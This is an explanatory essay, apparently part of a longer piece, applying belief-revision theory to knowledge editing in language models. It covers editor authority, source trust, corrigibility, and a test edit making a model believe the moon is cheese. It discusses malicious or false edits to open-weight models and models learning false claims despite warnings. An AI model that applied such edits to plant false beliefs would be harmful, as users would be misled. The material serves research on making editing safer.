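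The missing source matters because developers want different behavior in different situations. An AI system is corrigible if people can change its behavior even when it has an incentive not to change. The paper argues that if everyone trusted a belief, we would want a model to adopt it no matter how much it conflicted with the model's existing beliefs. A claim as extreme as 2 + 2 = 5 may be an exception.

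But members of the public also talk to these models, and some will ask a model to adopt false information. In a conversation, a model may keep its beliefs more accurate by doubting what users tell it. Developers may even want a model to resist some changes to its weights, such as fine-tuning that removes safeguards or brings back dangerous knowledge. Resistance, in the paper's sense, means that the change should be hard to make or that the altered model should express doubts about its own text.

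Editing benchmarks do not distinguish requests a model should accept from requests it should reject. The edit success metric counts every rejected request as a failure, so a model that correctly resisted a false edit would lose points.

### Does the editor's authority settle the matter?

One possible reply is that whoever runs the editor has already judged the new fact to be true. This would be the "complete reliance" that Dalal described. In that case, the model needs no source and should accept every edit.

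The case for giving new information precedence is convincing in the simplest situation. If a developer confirms that a company has a new chief executive and edits the model accordingly, nobody benefits if the model still gives the old name. In Hunter's terms, the developer is a fully trusted source, and ordinary AGM revision is correct for such a source.

However, a person who can change a model's weights may be wrong about the facts. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can edit it, and MEMIT's formula, for example, has no term for who requested the edit or whether it is true. Primacy therefore gives a false or malicious edit the same precedence as a correct one. Safeguards against bad edits have to come from outside the operation, through control over who may edit and checks on what they submit. The JNO method of Huang and colleagues did reject some edits, but because it predicted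 they would go badly, not because their source was doubtful.

Authority also doesn't supply the rest of the missing context. A model can accept on authority that a company has a new chief executive and still lack the information that the old one held the post until last week. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' test, an explanation made an unedited Qwen model much less likely to contradict a new fact, just as the school visit made the lunch with King Charles believable.

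The argument from the editor's authority is weakest for text that no one has checked sentence by sentence. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a million web pages has chosen the collection but cannot vouch for every claim in it. Nor can the developer vouch for the documents a model retrieves while answering a question, or for what users tell it. The argument therefore justifies primacy for individually verified edits, but the model or the people training it still need a way to determine which claims to accept from other text.

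### Do models weigh their sources?

Some evidence suggests that a model can learn to decide whether new information should take precedence. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* describes a 2024 study by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who found that during fine-tuning, language models sometimes learn more from data that has been a better guide to later data, and less from noisy data. They attribute this to meta-learning, in which the model learns from its training which kinds of text are worth learning from. If they are right, training may already give models some ability to revise beliefs rationally, which editing methods could use.

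This would be closer to Hunter's model of trust than to Dalal's principle, since the effect of a sentence would depend on its source. But a source could predict later data well and still be wrong, if it repeated a mistake that many other sources in that data also made.

The same paper cites a less encouraging result from Wan and colleagues (2024), who found that models answering questions from retrieved documents often rely on poor signs of trustworthiness. More recently, Mayne and colleagues found that models can learn a claim during training from documents that flag it as false. If so direct a warning can fail to prevent this, a subtler sign that a source is unreliable may well fail too.

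Models seem to keep better track of where new information came from when it is in a prompt. Sutradhar and Roger's untrained model usually named the prompt as its source, and Slocum and colleagues' models gave up false facts from a prompt more readily than ones learned from documents. Fine-tuning on documents therefore comes closer to giving new information primacy, and for the same reason it makes a false fact harder to correct.

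Models don't accept everything they read in a conversation, either. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* cites a 2023 study by Xu and colleagues, in which people could convince chatbots of some false claims but not others. The paper suggests that the difference could be related to how models infer an author's authority. That would be a crude form of credibility-limited revision in which nobody chose the set C. But the seven models in *AGM-Bench* (2026) usually accepted new information, which the benchmark counted as success because it was designed for them to do so.

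None of these experiments shows how well current models judge sources. A test of that would need to give a model the same claims from reliable and unreliable sources, and to include both true and false claims. If all the claims were false, a model that doubted everything would do as well as one that judged sources accurately.

### What if the moon were made of cheese?

Some edits would be hard to evaluate even if their source were beyond doubt. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* considers an edit that makes a model believe the moon is made of cheese. An evaluator would have to decide whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock, and how the solar system produced a moon of cheese. It is hard to imagine a plausible world in which the claim is true, let alone list everything else that would be true there.

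Developers would not normally want such an edit, but it would be a useful test of their tools. The philosophers W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian described beliefs as a web in which those at the core are harder to overturn than those at the edge, though any of them may need revising. Testing whether an editing method works on core beliefs requires trying to change some, but researchers are least able to say what the right result would be in these cases.

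Primacy is easy to check here, because one can ask the model what the moon is made of, but there is no standard for its other answers. Without protected rules, Dalal's operator would change the truth value of one atomic proposition and leave the moon rocks classified as rock. With protected rules, the result would depend on which parts of physics and history someone chose to protect. Screened revision would avoid the question by treating the moon's composition as a core belief and refusing the edit. Refusing is sensible in a conversation, but it defeats the purpose of the test.

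### Does a model have one set of beliefs?

All the theories so far assume a single set of beliefs K to revise, but a language model may not have one. It learns from text by many authors who disagree with each other. Some researchers therefore think it simulates agents, producing what a certain kind of author would write in a given context. On this view, only the simulated authors have beliefs, and an edit that pairs a prompt with an answer doesn't specify whose beliefs should change.

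This could explain why some edits work in one context and fail in another. Slocum and colleagues' model, for example, applied a false law of gravity in physics problems but rejected it when checking a text, perhaps because the two requests led it to imitate different authors, only one of whom had "learned" the new law. But a faulty editing method could also cause this behavior, as could a model having its own beliefs and failing to keep them consistent. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* notes that these explanations are hard to tell apart, so a failed edit is not clear evidence against the method that made it.

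There is also a case for treating a model as having beliefs of its own. After learning to predict text, most chatbots are trained further using human ratings that reward truthful and consistent answers. This pushes a model towards a single view of the world, which some philosophers and computer scientists argue is enough for it to have beliefs. Nobody knows how strong this effect is, and models remain much less coherent than people.

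On a third view, a model is like a database, which has no aim of its own to be truthful or consistent. Dalal's principle was written for knowledge bases, which are similar but come with a procedure that computes what their contents entail. If a language model is only a store of what its developers put in, one can't reasonably expect it to work out the consequences of an edit, and the developers are responsible for keeping its contents consistent.
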